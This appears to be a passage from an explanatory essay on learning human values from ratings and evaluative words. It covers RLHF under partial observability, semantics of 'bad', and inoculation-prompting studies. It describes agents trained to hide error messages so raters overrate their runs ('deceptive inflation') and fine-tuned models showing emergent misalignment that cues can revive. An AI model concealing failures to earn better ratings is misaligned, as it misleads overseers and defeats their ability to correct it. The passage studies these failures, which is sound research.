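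Researchers can also fix the desires and solve for the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study of professional tennis players in which Anderson and colleagues recovered what servers believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning the game. The researchers could do this because they assumed that a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and because they restricted the form the beliefs could take. The assumption about the goal is very reasonable for a professional in a match. But a server might also want to spare a sore shoulder, or dread double-faulting in front of a crowd, and then the same serves would imply different beliefs.

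Asking players where they aim isn't a simple substitute for watching them serve. *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026) compared where college players said they were aiming with where their serves tended to land, and both with the best target for a player of that accuracy. The stated targets were consistently too aggressive, while the serves centred further inside the court, much closer to the best target. An observer might conclude from the stated targets that the players overrate their accuracy, but from the serves that they judge it about right.

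### Rating what one cannot see

AI developers learn much about people's preferences from ratings, which also depend on both beliefs and desires. In RLHF, a learning algorithm uses a person's many comparisons to infer how much she values each kind of AI behaviour. If she sees everything that happened and her choices follow the Boltzmann model, unlimited comparisons determine the value of every possible run of the AI, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best.

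Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what happens when she doesn't see everything. In their model the AI agent observes the true course of events, $s$, so its own beliefs are not in question. The rater sees only an observation, $o$, such as a log file, and forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$ about what happened. What she compares is the value she expects given each log:

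$$\bar G(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s),$$

where $G(s)$ is how much the course of events $s$ is really worth to her. A standard learner ignores the difference and attributes $\bar G$ to the events themselves. The agent then trains to produce whatever looks best to the rater.

Their main example is an agent that installs software for a user and can redirect error messages so that the system discards them. Invented numbers can illustrate how this misleads a rater. A working installation is worth 10 to her, no attempt is worth 0, and a failure with a visible error message is worth −4. A failure with the error hidden is worth −6, because she will have to discover it herself later.

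She compares two runs, and the installation fails in both. The first log shows the error, so she values that run correctly at −4. The second log is empty. She thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80 percent chance that it never tried, which gives

$$0.2 \times (-6) + 0.8 \times 0 = -1.2.$$

So she prefers the second run, although it is worse by her own standards. The learner infers that hiding the error raised the run's value by 2.8, when it actually lowered it by 2. She would have ranked the two runs correctly if she had thought the probability of a hidden failure was above two thirds.

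Now suppose installations succeed half the time. The table compares three policies by their true value and by how they look to this rater and to a more suspicious one. The suspicious rater thinks an empty log means a hidden failure 90 percent of the time.

| What the agent does | True value | As the trusting rater sees it | As the suspicious rater sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never attempts the installation | 0 | −1.2 | −5.4 |
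| Installs and shows any errors | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Installs and hides any errors | 2 | 4.4 | 2.3 |

The two raters want the same things, but training on the trusting rater's comparisons produces an agent that hides errors, while training on the other's produces one that shows them. Lang and colleagues trained agents on a simulated version of this choice, and the agents switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the point the theory predicted.

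The raters' disagreement about the empty log is an example of factual dependence, since either of them could check the machine to see whether the software was there. The trusting rater's estimate of 20 percent might have been fair for the agents she had met before, but it is badly wrong for the agent that her ratings produce, because every empty log from that agent hides a failure. If she knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly from it, its behaviour would on average look as good to her as it was, though Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

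### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues call what happened with the trusting rater deceptive inflation. Compared with the truly best policy, the agent's policy looks better to her and makes her overestimate its results more. The researchers adopt a definition of deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. By this definition, an agent that earns better ratings by hiding errors is deceptive even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

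The other failure is overjustification, in which the agent gives up something valuable so that the rater won't underestimate it. They compare it to a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could report last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan, but instead takes the whole hour to report every detail. The adviser learns more about the past week but is worse off, because no time is left to plan. In the software case, suppose that a successful quiet installation is worth 10, and one that fills the log with messages is worth 8 because the rater dislikes long logs. If she thinks a quiet log means a 60 percent chance of success and a 40 percent chance that the agent did nothing, which is worth 0, she values the quiet installation at only 6, so the agent learns to fill the log.

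They prove that these two failures cover all the cases, provided that each course of events always produces the same observation. If training leads to a policy that isn't truly best, and the truly best policy isn't the best-looking one, then the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is short. Write $J$ for a policy's true value, $J_{\text{obs}}$ for how good it looks, and $E^+$ and $E^-$ for the average amounts by which the rater over- and underestimates it. By definition,

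$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-.$$

The trained policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best policy, so $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger for the trained policy. This means that either $E^+$ is larger, which is deceptive inflation, or $E^-$ is smaller, which is overjustification. In the table, $E^+$ rises from 0 to 2.4 and $E^-$ stays at 0.

### Interpreting ratings through the rater's beliefs

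If the problem comes from assuming the rater saw everything, an obvious remedy is to model what she believes. If the model included her belief that the empty log probably meant no attempt was made, the learner could apply her rating to not trying rather than to the hidden failure.

Even with a perfect model of her beliefs, this may not be enough. Lang and colleagues prove that her comparisons determine the true values only up to changes that cancel out under every belief she forms. The trusting rater's belief about an empty log is 20 percent hidden failure and 80 percent no attempt. Add 8 to the value of a hidden failure, subtract 2 from the value of no attempt, and the average doesn't move:

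$$0.2 \times 8 - 0.8 \times 2 = 0.$$

A person with these altered values would give the same ratings as the real rater. But for that person a hidden failure is worth 2 and a visible one −4, so the policy of hiding errors is worth 6 and the policy of showing them is worth 3. Unlike potential-based shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy is best. A learner that happens to settle on the altered values will produce an agent that hides errors, even though the learner has a perfect model of the real rater's beliefs.

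The ambiguity does not always arise. If the rater also compared some runs in which the log stated that the agent had skipped the installation, those comparisons would determine the value of not attempting it, and her rating of the empty log would then determine the value of a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues tested the remedy, a learner given the rater's beliefs, with a simulated rater in four versions of their two software tasks. This learner found the best policy in three versions, while the standard learner found it in none. In the fourth, the ambiguity remained and the agent kept hiding errors. The ambiguity also remained in one of the three successful versions, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck.

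A rater's beliefs in this model are probabilities over every possible course of events, which nobody has. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace them with something closer to how people think. They suppose that a person judges behaviour by its features, such as "the hand is near the ball" or "the hand has grasped the ball". Her ontology, the set of concepts in which she describes the world, assigns each course of events $s$ a list of true feature strengths, $\lambda(s)$. Each observation $o$ leads her to a list of believed strengths, $\epsilon(o)$, which may be quite different. Her values are a list of weights, $w$, one for each feature. Then

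$$G(s) = \lambda(s)\cdot w, \qquad \bar G(o) = \epsilon(o)\cdot w.$$

The learner knows $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$, hears her verdicts on the observations, and has to find the true values $G$.

In a 2017 experiment, an AI was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. People watching on video sometimes gave good ratings when the hand was only in front of the ball. A learning algorithm that accounted for their belief that the hand had grasped the ball could infer that they liked grasping, and reward that from then on. Lang and Forré distinguish this error, which comes from a limited view, from errors caused by a lack of competence. A rater can read every line of an attempted mathematical proof and still be unable to tell whether it is correct. She may also be unable to turn her values into a number, even if she judges every feature correctly.

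Their version of the ambiguity is easiest to see with two features. Suppose that in every video the rater believes either that the hand is near the ball and has grasped it, or that it is neither near nor grasping. From her ratings, the learner can then infer only the sum of the weights she gives the two features, so it can't tell whether she cares about grasping or just about closeness. It could separate the weights if she rated one video in which she believes the hand is near the ball but hasn't grasped it. In general, the ambiguity disappears when every combination of features that can really occur can be made by adding and scaling the combinations she believes she saw. Her beliefs can be wrong about every video, as long as they vary enough and the learner knows what they are.

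Nobody has a list of a person's features, let alone her beliefs about them. Lang and Forré therefore look for a model that "covers" the true one, which means it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true one allows. If such a model is also free of ambiguity, it can replace the true one. A model covers the true one when its features can be translated linearly into the person's own features in a way that agrees with her beliefs about each observation. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, which may contain many of the concepts people use. This proposal is preliminary, and they have not tried it. The translation has to reproduce what a rater believed happened in a video, including her mistakes, so an AI model's representation of what actually happened would not be enough.

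### Beliefs about what the agent can do

A rater can see everything in two videos and still judge them by a belief about something neither shows. In one video, a car waits behind a slow driver. In the other, a car overtakes safely and legally. Which behaviour is better to encourage depends on whether the second car could overtake again without swerving into somebody.

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether such beliefs affect ratings. They randomly assigned 259 people to three groups. One group first watched a simulated self-driving car obey the law and overtake successfully, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, the car followed the same route legally, once quickly and once cautiously. After attention checks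 and random removals to even out the groups, 46 people remained in each.

People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving. The difference was statistically significant ($p = 0.015$) but small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group ($p = 0.229$ for the crash video and 0.847 for the good-driving video). The analysis included only answers that people said they were extremely confident in, to exclude careless responses.

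A participant who has just watched a crash may believe the car is less safe, or may care more about crashes for the next few minutes. Either would make her favour caution. Dandekar and colleagues have some evidence for the first explanation. They asked people what skills the car still needed to learn, and had GPT-4, a language model, score the replies for how safe they made the car sound. The scores were lower in the group that had seen the crash. This makes a change in belief likely, but it doesn't rule out a change in what people cared about as well.

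They also simulated how such beliefs affect training. An agent had to cross a seven-by-seven grid to a goal without falling off a cliff, and at each step it had a fixed chance of moving at random. A simulated rater compared the agent's paths using an assumed value for that chance, which might be wrong. The table gives the agent's average return after training.

| Chance of a random move that the rater assumed | Real chance 0% | Real chance 10% | Real chance 30% | Real chance 50% |
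|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Raters with the correct belief got the best results in three of the four columns, though only narrowly in the 30 percent column. In the 10 percent column, raters who wrongly thought the agent was flawless got better results than those who were right about it. When the agent was clumsier than that, raters who thought it was flawless taught it to walk along the cliff edge, where it often fell off.

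Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on how much a rater's misjudgement can worsen the trained agent's policy. Their proof covers a simplified setting in which raters compare single steps without random error and the agent learns each situation separately. If a rater misjudges the long-run value of one action by $\delta$, the agent loses at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ compared with the best policy that any ratings could have produced. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, the loss is at most ten times the misjudgement.

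### When the model of the rater is wrong

All these remedies need somebody to know what the rater believes. Go back to the trusting rater, and suppose that her comparisons have already fixed the value of no attempt at 0, so that no ambiguity remains. She rates an empty log at −1.2. A learner that assumes she suspects a hidden failure with probability $q$ will calculate the value of a hidden failure as

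$$-1.2 / q.$$

At the true value, $q = 0.2$, this gives −6. If the learner assumes 40 percent, it gets −3, which makes a hidden failure look better than a visible one at −4, so the agent goes back to hiding errors. If the learner assumes 10 percent, it gets −12, which is far too low but does no harm, because the agent still shows its errors. The agent goes back to hiding errors only when the learner assumes more than 30 percent.

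The learner can't tell from her ratings which $q$ is right, because each fits them perfectly with its own value for a hidden failure. The umbrella example had the same problem, except that the unknown belief there was a forecast and here it is a suspicion. The verdict on hiding errors now depends on the learner's beliefs about the rater, rather than on the rater's beliefs about the agent.

Modelling her beliefs can still be worthwhile, since an approximate model may be much better than assuming she sees everything. Lang and colleagues prove that, once the ambiguity is gone, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. This is more encouraging than the result for planners, where arbitrarily small errors could do almost arbitrarily large damage. But how small the error has to be depends on the case. If the learner assumes that the trusting rater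 suspects a hidden failure 22 percent of the time instead of 20, it infers about −5.5 instead of −6, which is harmless. For a rater who suspects one only 2 percent of the time, the same two-point error changes the inferred value from −6 to −3.

The learner may also have a poor model of the world. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that can't see the true state of the world either. It has to infer what probably happened from observations, using an approximate model of how the world changes and what each state looks like. The ratings are sound, since they follow the beliefs that a correct model would give, so the paper examines how much errors in the learner's model affect what it learns.

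At each step the flaws in the model add a fresh error of at most $c$ to the learner's beliefs, where $c$ grows in proportion to the flaws, and a fraction $\alpha$ of the older error can survive. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that the expected error in belief after $t$ steps is at most

$$c\,\frac{1-\alpha^t}{1-\alpha}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the error never exceeds $2c$, however long the run, and if $\alpha$ is 0.9, it never exceeds $10c$. The proof requires $\alpha$ to be below 1, which roughly means that the influence of past events must keep fading. Many situations don't satisfy this. An installation that has failed stays failed until someone repairs it, so an early error about whether it worked need not fade, and the theorem doesn't bound it.

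The errors in belief then carry over into the inferred reward. One part of the bound on the error in that reward shrinks as people supply more comparisons, roughly with the square root of their number. The other parts depend on the errors in belief, and more comparisons do not directly reduce them. The bound therefore gives no reason to expect that more ratings will make up for a bad model of what was rated, though it is only an upper limit and doesn't prove that the error must persist.

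Another option is to improve the rater's beliefs instead of modelling them. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing some evaluations in which she sees everything with cheaper ones in which she doesn't, or letting her question the agent about what happened. Questioning the agent depends on getting honest answers from it, which remains an unsolved problem. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about an agent's known limits and regularly showing them videos of how it currently behaves. They warn that the videos have to be representative, because they could also be used to steer a rater's beliefs instead of correcting them. For example, a developer who showed raters only successful installations would teach them to take an empty log as a sign of success.

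## How does context settle what someone means by calling a behaviour bad?

Listeners can be unsure what someone means by calling an AI's behaviour bad, even if she has watched everything it does and has no false beliefs about it. Steiner thinks evaluative words depend on a model of the world that the speaker rarely mentions, and he illustrates this with two uses of "like".

When Steiner says "I like dancing", the model he has in mind treats dancing as one of the activities that make up a day, like playing computer games or taking the bus. When he says "I like tasting sugar", the model is made up of much briefer states, such as feeling sandpaper or stretching his back, and covers little beyond his body and whatever touches it. People understand both sentences without confusion, but an AI that put both preferences on one scale could go badly wrong. If it counted only moments of pleasant sensation,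 it might keep him at home eating sugar and never let him go dancing, which Steiner thinks is obviously not what he wants.

He compares how listeners find the right model to how they read a Winograd schema, a sentence whose pronoun they can resolve only by knowing something about the world. In "The workers put down the boxes because they were tired", "they" means the workers. Replacing "tired" with "heavy" makes "they" mean the boxes, although the grammar is the same. The comparison is imperfect because the workers and the boxes both appear in the sentence, while someone who says "that was bad" may have any of many standards in mind and mention none of them.

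### A word that needs a noun

Peter Geach, in *Good and Evil* (1956), argued that "good" and "bad" need a noun to make a complete claim. If a man can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, together they know that it is a red car. But they could not learn that it is a good car by combining "it is good" and "it is a car", because there is no such thing as seeing that something is simply good. Geach puts "good" in the same class as "big", since a big flea is not a big animal.

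"Good" and "bad" can have a clear meaning in each use even though the standard varies with the noun. Geach compares this to the phrase "the square of". No single number turns every number into its square when you multiply by it, but each number has a definite square. Similarly, a good knife and a good stomach have little in common, but anyone who knows what knives and stomachs are for can tell what makes each of them good. On this view, the listener has to work out which noun the speaker has in mind, and that noun determines the standard.

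Geach thought some nouns, such as "event", were too empty to supply a standard of good and bad. In his example, the murder of Caesar was bad for Caesar as a living creature but a fine end for someone who hoped that people would worship him as a god, and one could call it a good or bad act by his killers. But he thought it senseless to ask whether it was a good or bad *event*. Magdalena Kaufmann (2026) gives a similar example in *Priority modality*, a survey of how languages express rules, goals and wishes. If a governor shakes hands with a prisoner, the prisoner also shakes hands with the governor, but the rules may allow the governor to do it and forbid the prisoner.

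A user who says "that was bad" after her AI assistant deletes some duplicate files leaves out the noun that would say what the deletion was a bad example of. The deletion may have been perfectly good tidying but poor conduct for an assistant that nobody had asked to delete anything.

Some philosophers reply to Geach that "bad" can stand alone. A person who hates nuclear weapons may call a missile bad while admitting that it is an excellent missile. Geach could answer that she means building it was a bad act, which supplies a noun. This keeps his view intact, but the listener has to infer the noun. Even a stated noun may not settle what "bad" means. Geach admitted that it is much harder to get from "human act" to "bad human act" than from "knife" to "bad knife", though he believed it could be done. "AI assistant" seems closer to "human act" than to "knife", because people use assistants for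 so many different things.

### Facts and ideals

Linguists have worked out in more detail what a listener has to supply, mainly for words like "must" and "ought". The standard theory is Angelika Kratzer's, which she began to set out in English in *What ‘must’ and ‘can’ must and can mean* (1977) and revised thoroughly in *The Notional Category of Modality* (2012). On this theory, "must" has one neutral meaning, which context completes. Menéndez-Benito (2007) gives Kratzer's evidence in *Quick Introduction to the Semantics of Modals*. We can say "In view of what the law provides, John must go to jail" and "In view of the present state of his nose, John must sneeze". The opening phrases add information, but they would be redundant if "must" had separate legal and bodily senses built in.

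What context supplies has two parts. The *modal base* is a set of relevant facts, and it determines which possibilities are open. The *ordering source* is a set of ideals, such as laws, goals or wishes, and it ranks those possibilities. Call the set of ideals $G$. A possibility $u$ is at least as good as $v$ if $u$ satisfies every ideal that $v$ satisfies:

$$\{p \in G : p \text{ holds in } v\} \subseteq \{p \in G : p \text{ holds in } u\}.$$

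"It must be that $q$" is then true if $q$ holds in all the best possibilities that the facts leave open.

Menéndez-Benito uses the example of John, who has blocked a driveway, to show why the theory needs both parts. The law requires that nobody block a driveway and that anybody who does pay a fine. No possibility both matches the facts and obeys the law completely, because John has already broken it. Any claim about all the members of an empty set is trivially true, so if we considered only such possibilities, it would be true both that John must pay a fine and that he must not. If we instead rank the possibilities in which he blocked the driveway by how well they obey the law, he pays the fine in all the highest-ranked ones, so he must pay.

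Saying "that was bad" of something an agent did comes close to saying "it ought not to have done that", although "bad" itself isn't a word of this kind. The table applies the theory to an assistant that finds some files, has no instructions about them, and can delete or leave them.

| Facts about the files | Ideal | Best options | Ought it to leave them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless duplicates | It deletes nothing without permission | Leave | Yes |
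| Worthless duplicates | The user loses nothing of value | Leave or delete | Not necessarily |
| Valuable, and the only copies | It deletes nothing without permission | Leave | Yes |
| Valuable, and the only copies | The user loses nothing of value | Leave | Yes |

The facts correspond to the world model and the ideals to the values. Two people who both care only about loss can disagree because one of them thinks that the files were the only copies. That is factual dependence, and a look at the disk would resolve it. If they agree that the files were duplicates and one of them judges by permission and the other by loss, the disk is no help. (Whether the facts should be the true ones or only those the agent had access to is a dispute of its own, which Caso (2026), in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*, takes up.)

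Speakers need a vocabulary before they can state any facts or ideals. This theory takes that vocabulary for granted, whereas Steiner's models supply it. The models in the dancing and sugar examples differ in vocabulary, since one describes a life in hours and the other in sensations. Kaufmann also notes that linguists still have trouble predicting which facts belong in the modal base.

Context leaves more unsettled when the ideal is "what she wants". In Kratzer's theory, an ordering source is a function that gives a set of ideals for each way the world might be. A listener can learn from context that "bad" means "against what the smoker wants", but not whether she wants her cigarettes. Two observers who read her behaviour differently will therefore judge it by different ideals. So the judgments in Armstrong and Mindermann's examples still depend on interpretation after context has settled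 the meaning of "bad".

Laws have a milder version of this problem. Kaufmann reports an objection by another linguist, Nauze, that the Dutch tobacco law already contains the word "forbidden", the kind of word the theory is supposed to explain. Before applying the theory, someone has to turn "it is forbidden to sell tobacco to under-16s" into a description of a world where nobody does. Kaufmann doesn't think the objection is fatal, and for tobacco the translation is easy. It would be harder for an instruction such as "the assistant must not delete anything important".

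Even a clear "ought" may not give anyone a reason to act. *The Language of Reasons and Ought* argues that accepting Kratzer's theory often leaves open whether a person has any reason to do what she ought to do in the relevant sense. For example, a burglar ought to wear gloves given his goals, but that leaves open whether he has any reason to wear them.

People also seem to judge by only a small part of what a person wants. "If you want to go to Harlem, you have to take the A-train" sounds true even when the listener is trying to get to Hoboken. Suppose instead that she has two equally good ways to reach Harlem, but her favourite footballer is on the A-train. Even if she would love to meet him, it still sounds false that she *has to* take the A-train to get to Harlem. Kaufmann presents such sentences as a difficulty for the standard theory, which ranks possibilities by all the person's goals.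 Stephen Finlay, in *‘Ought’: Out of Order*, would drop the ordering source for normative words and tie each "ought" to a particular end. These examples suit Steiner's view, since speakers can apparently say what somebody has to do without a complete ranking of what that person wants. But these sentences name a goal, and "that was bad" usually doesn't.

Grammar can narrow down what someone means in ways one might credit to context. For example, if a city requires neighbours to have a fence they don't want, they can say "We need to put up a fence", whereas "We need a fence" would suggest that they want it. The grammar of "that was bad" gives no comparable clue to what the speaker means.

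### Guessing the standard from the words

A listener who has to guess can treat the speaker's words as evidence. In *rational speech act* models of conversation, the listener assumes that the speaker chose her words sensibly, and works backwards by Bayes' rule. If $m$ is a possible meaning and $u$ is what she said, then

$$P(m \mid u) = \frac{P(u \mid m)\,P(m)}{\sum_{m'} P(u \mid m')\,P(m')}.$$

The usual way to fill in $P(u \mid m)$ is to imagine a speaker who wants to be understood without wasting effort:

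$$P(u \mid m) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log P_0(m \mid u) - c(u)]\big).$$

Here $P_0(m \mid u)$ is the chance that a completely literal listener would take $u$ to mean $m$, $c(u)$ is the effort of saying $u$, and $\alpha$ is how reliably the speaker picks the better option. The formula again assumes Boltzmann rationality, this time in the choice of words.

Go back to the assistant that deletes worthless duplicates unasked and hears "that was bad". Two standards come to mind, one about permission and one about loss. Before hearing her, the assistant has no reason to favour either, so each gets a probability of 0.5. If she cares about permission, she would very probably complain, say with a probability of 0.9. If she cares about loss, she has little to complain about, say 0.1. The probability that she means permission is then

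$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9.$$

The numbers are invented, but changing them shows how much depends on the situation.

| Situation | Prior for permission | Chance of "bad" if she means permission | Chance of "bad" if she means loss | Posterior for permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless duplicates, nobody asked | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Valuable only copies, nobody asked | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
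| Valuable only copies, deleted at her request | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Worthless duplicates, nobody asked, but she has complained about lost work all week | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The deletion did the most damage in the second row, but the complaint is equally likely under either standard, so the assistant learns nothing about which standard she meant. It learns most when the act was bad by one standard and harmless by the other.

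Her not saying "you should have asked" is also evidence. If half the users who mind about permission would say that instead, the chance that such a user says "that was bad" halves from 0.9 to 0.45, and the posterior in the first row falls to about 0.82.

A wrong guess about what the user meant would show in the assistant's behaviour the next day. An assistant that has learned to avoid loss will keep deleting duplicates without asking, perhaps after checking them more carefully, while one that has learned to seek permission will ask even before deleting rubbish. If the guess has a one in ten chance of being wrong and the user is in the next room, it would usually be better to ask her what she meant.

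This depends on the assistant's model of the speaker. She may not know that the files were duplicates. If she believes she has lost a week's work, she is as likely to complain about loss as about permission, and the posterior probability that she means permission drops from 0.9 to 0.5. The same problem arose with Lang and colleagues' raters, but here the uncertain belief is about a folder, and the assistant needs it to interpret a word.

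The calculation also assumes that she had one of the two standards in mind. Often that is true, and she can say which. But an annoyed person may call something bad before she has a particular standard in mind, and when the assistant asks, she may decide on the spot instead of remembering. Even if the assistant is certain that she meant permission, it can't tell from that how much permission matters to her compared with a tidy disk. What someone meant by a word is mostly an ordinary question of fact, so it can have a right answer even if Steiner is correct that no single model of her values is the right one.

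### What an act teaches a language model

In experiments, language models have learned different things from the same behaviour depending on the words around it. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models, meaning they trained them further, on a narrow set of examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code. The models became worse in ways unrelated to code, such as promoting anti-human views, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. The effect was much weaker when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for an educational purpose.

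One can read this as an inference about character, like the inference about the user's complaint. Suppose 5 percent of assistants are malicious, a malicious one inserts a security hole 90 percent of the time, and an honest one does so by mistake 5 percent of the time. An unrequested hole then raises the probability of malice from 5 percent to about 49 percent. If the user asked for the hole to teach a class, honest and malicious assistants would both provide it, so the probability stays at 5 percent. Nobody has shown that a network in training does this calculation, but it makes the result less surprising.

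In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) deliberately added context to training examples. They included an instruction asking for the unwanted trait, then removed it for testing. In a toy version, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capitals. When "You always speak in Spanish" preceded the examples, the trained model answered new questions in English, often still in capitals. In another version, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without the instruction, the trained model answered in Spanish about 60 percent of the time. When the instruction preceded only the Spanish examples, the model reliably answered in French.

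The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" had a similar effect on emergent misalignment. The model still learned to write insecure code, but its wider misalignment fell substantially. Misalignment also fell when the training data contained only harmless but odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Without the instruction, training on these tastes had made the model misaligned. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the examples less surprising, which puts less pressure on the model to change its general character during training.

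When the insecure code is requested for a lesson, writing it is honest. The "evil assistant" instruction offers no such excuse and, if anything, makes the code look worse, while confining it to a special role. Both reduce the spread of misalignment, so the experiments are better evidence that context changes what an act is a sign of than that context changes whether the act is bad.

The content of the instruction clearly matters. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction describing a model whose code often has subtle errors worked, while a placebo with nearly the same wording but no mention of errors didn't. They also taught a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, that "Alice" answers in capitals and "Bob" in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these invented associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned them. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called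 *Inoculation Prompting*, measured how strongly various instructions brought out a bad behaviour before training and how well they protected against it afterwards. The correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 across four settings. It was imperfect partly because three instructions that produced a lot of sycophancy protected poorly against it.

Later work found that the right cue could still bring out the behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common ways of reducing emergent misalignment can leave it in place in contexts that resemble the training data. Its tests included putting ordinary questions inside a web application template. Tan and colleagues had already found that telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could bring back the wider misalignment, which they couldn't explain. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) gives rates for models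 whose inoculation instructions had included an invented word for quarantine.

| Cue at test time | Misalignment on questions like those in training | Misalignment on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Quarantine | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Simulation | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Sandbox | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Even an instruction that *negated* the original one often set off the misaligned behaviour. A person who hears "you are not in quarantine" doesn't start behaving as if she were. The strength of this effect varied widely between training runs, but it suggests that these models had learned to respond to a word more than to the meaning of the whole sentence. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), however, found that in two sizes of Qwen2.5 model, the prompts that best revived a suppressed behaviour were those that put the model into an internal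 state close to its state during training. This similarity predicted the revival better than similarity in the prompts' wording or meaning, though the evidence is only correlational.

The researchers kept their standard of misalignment fixed, and the context changed only how often a model fell short of it. None of these models had to work out what anybody meant by "bad". The results support a weaker point, which is that when an AI is trained on examples or verdicts, leaving out the context of an example can change what the AI learns from it.

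### Do people with different standards talk past each other?

Suppose the user tells a colleague that the assistant's deletion was bad, and he replies, "No, it wasn't. They were duplicates." If she means that it acted without permission and he means that she lost nothing, they are both right. The worry is that all disagreements about AI behaviour work this way. If what each speaker means by "bad" depends on their own world model, then people with different models can never contradict each other about whether an AI behaved badly, and their arguments are only misunderstandings.

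Some disputes about whether a behaviour is bad are only misunderstandings about which standard is meant, and a clearer sentence ends them. A single sentence can easily involve several standards. Kaufmann gives the example "Exactly two children have to win", said of a race that can have only one winner. The sentence can be true if two children each have parents who insist on victory, and the speaker needn't side with either family.

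But the user may answer, "I know I lost nothing. It was still bad", and the colleague may keep disagreeing. Both now understand what the other cares about, so if "bad" meant "bad by my standard", they should have nothing left to argue about.

Relativists such as the philosopher John MacFarlane would say that the user and her colleague are discussing a single claim, whose truth depends on the standard of the person assessing it. "The deletion was bad" is true by the user's standard and false by her colleague's. No single standard makes both her assertion and his denial correct, so they do disagree. This fits the feeling that he has contradicted her, but it gives neither of them a reason to change their mind, and it would be a mistake to apply it to every case. Someone who calls a serve a bad tennis stroke doesn't disagree with someone who says it wasn't a bad thing to do to one's opponent,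 because, as Geach would point out, they have different nouns in mind.

Another reply is that the two are arguing about how to use the word. If a harbour committee charges a fee for boats, two members who know everything about canoes could still argue over whether a canoe is a boat, because the answer decides whether canoe owners pay. Philosophers call this a metalinguistic negotiation, in which people use a word to press for a particular way of using it. Similarly, the assistant will go on deleting duplicates unasked if the user and her colleague agree to judge "bad" by whether anything was lost, but it will stop if they agree to judge it by whether the assistant had permission.

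The user might object that she is talking about the assistant, not about a word. That objection is fair if the theory implies that a new definition would satisfy her. It is less convincing if the theory claims only that she and her colleague disagree about which standard they should hold the assistant to, since people can argue about that without realizing it. They can also give reasons for preferring one standard to another. Her colleague can point out how many requests for permission she would have to answer in a week, and she can reply that one day the assistant will mistake her only copy for a duplicate.

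## Whose model of the world decides whether an AI did harm?

Suppose the assistant makes the mistake the user feared. It finds two files with the same name and size, takes them for duplicates and deletes one, which was her only copy of a report. She and her colleague now both judge the deletion by what she lost. They may still disagree about whether the assistant did something bad, because they can judge it by the facts, by the assistant's model of the facts, or by their own. The assistant believed the file was a duplicate. The colleague believes last night's backup saved the report, and doesn't know that the backup failed.

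The colleague will change his mind when he opens the backup. The assistant's mistake is harder to deal with because everyone can know exactly what it got wrong and still disagree about whether the error excuses the deletion.

### Ten miners and two shafts

Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, discuss a puzzle about acting on incomplete information. Ten miners are together in either shaft A or shaft B, and flood water is rising. Rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block the one the miners are in, all ten live. If they block the other, all the water goes into the miners' shaft and all ten drown. If they block neither, both shafts fill halfway and only the lowest miner drowns. The rescuers don't know which shaft the miners are in, so each is 50 percent likely.

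Blocking shaft A saves, on average,

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5$$

miners, and so does blocking shaft B. Blocking neither saves nine for certain. Kolodny and MacFarlane take it as obvious that the rescuers ought to block neither.

The rescuers know, however, that blocking neither shaft is not the best thing they could do, because blocking the shaft the miners are in would save one more. So "do whatever is most likely to be best" is bad advice here. It would lead them to block a shaft, since each shaft has an even chance of being the best one to block and blocking neither has no chance of being best. If the probability that the miners are in A is $p$, blocking A saves $10p$ of them on average, which is more than nine only when $p$ is above 0.9, so even rescuers who are 80 percent sure the miners are in A should block neither shaft.

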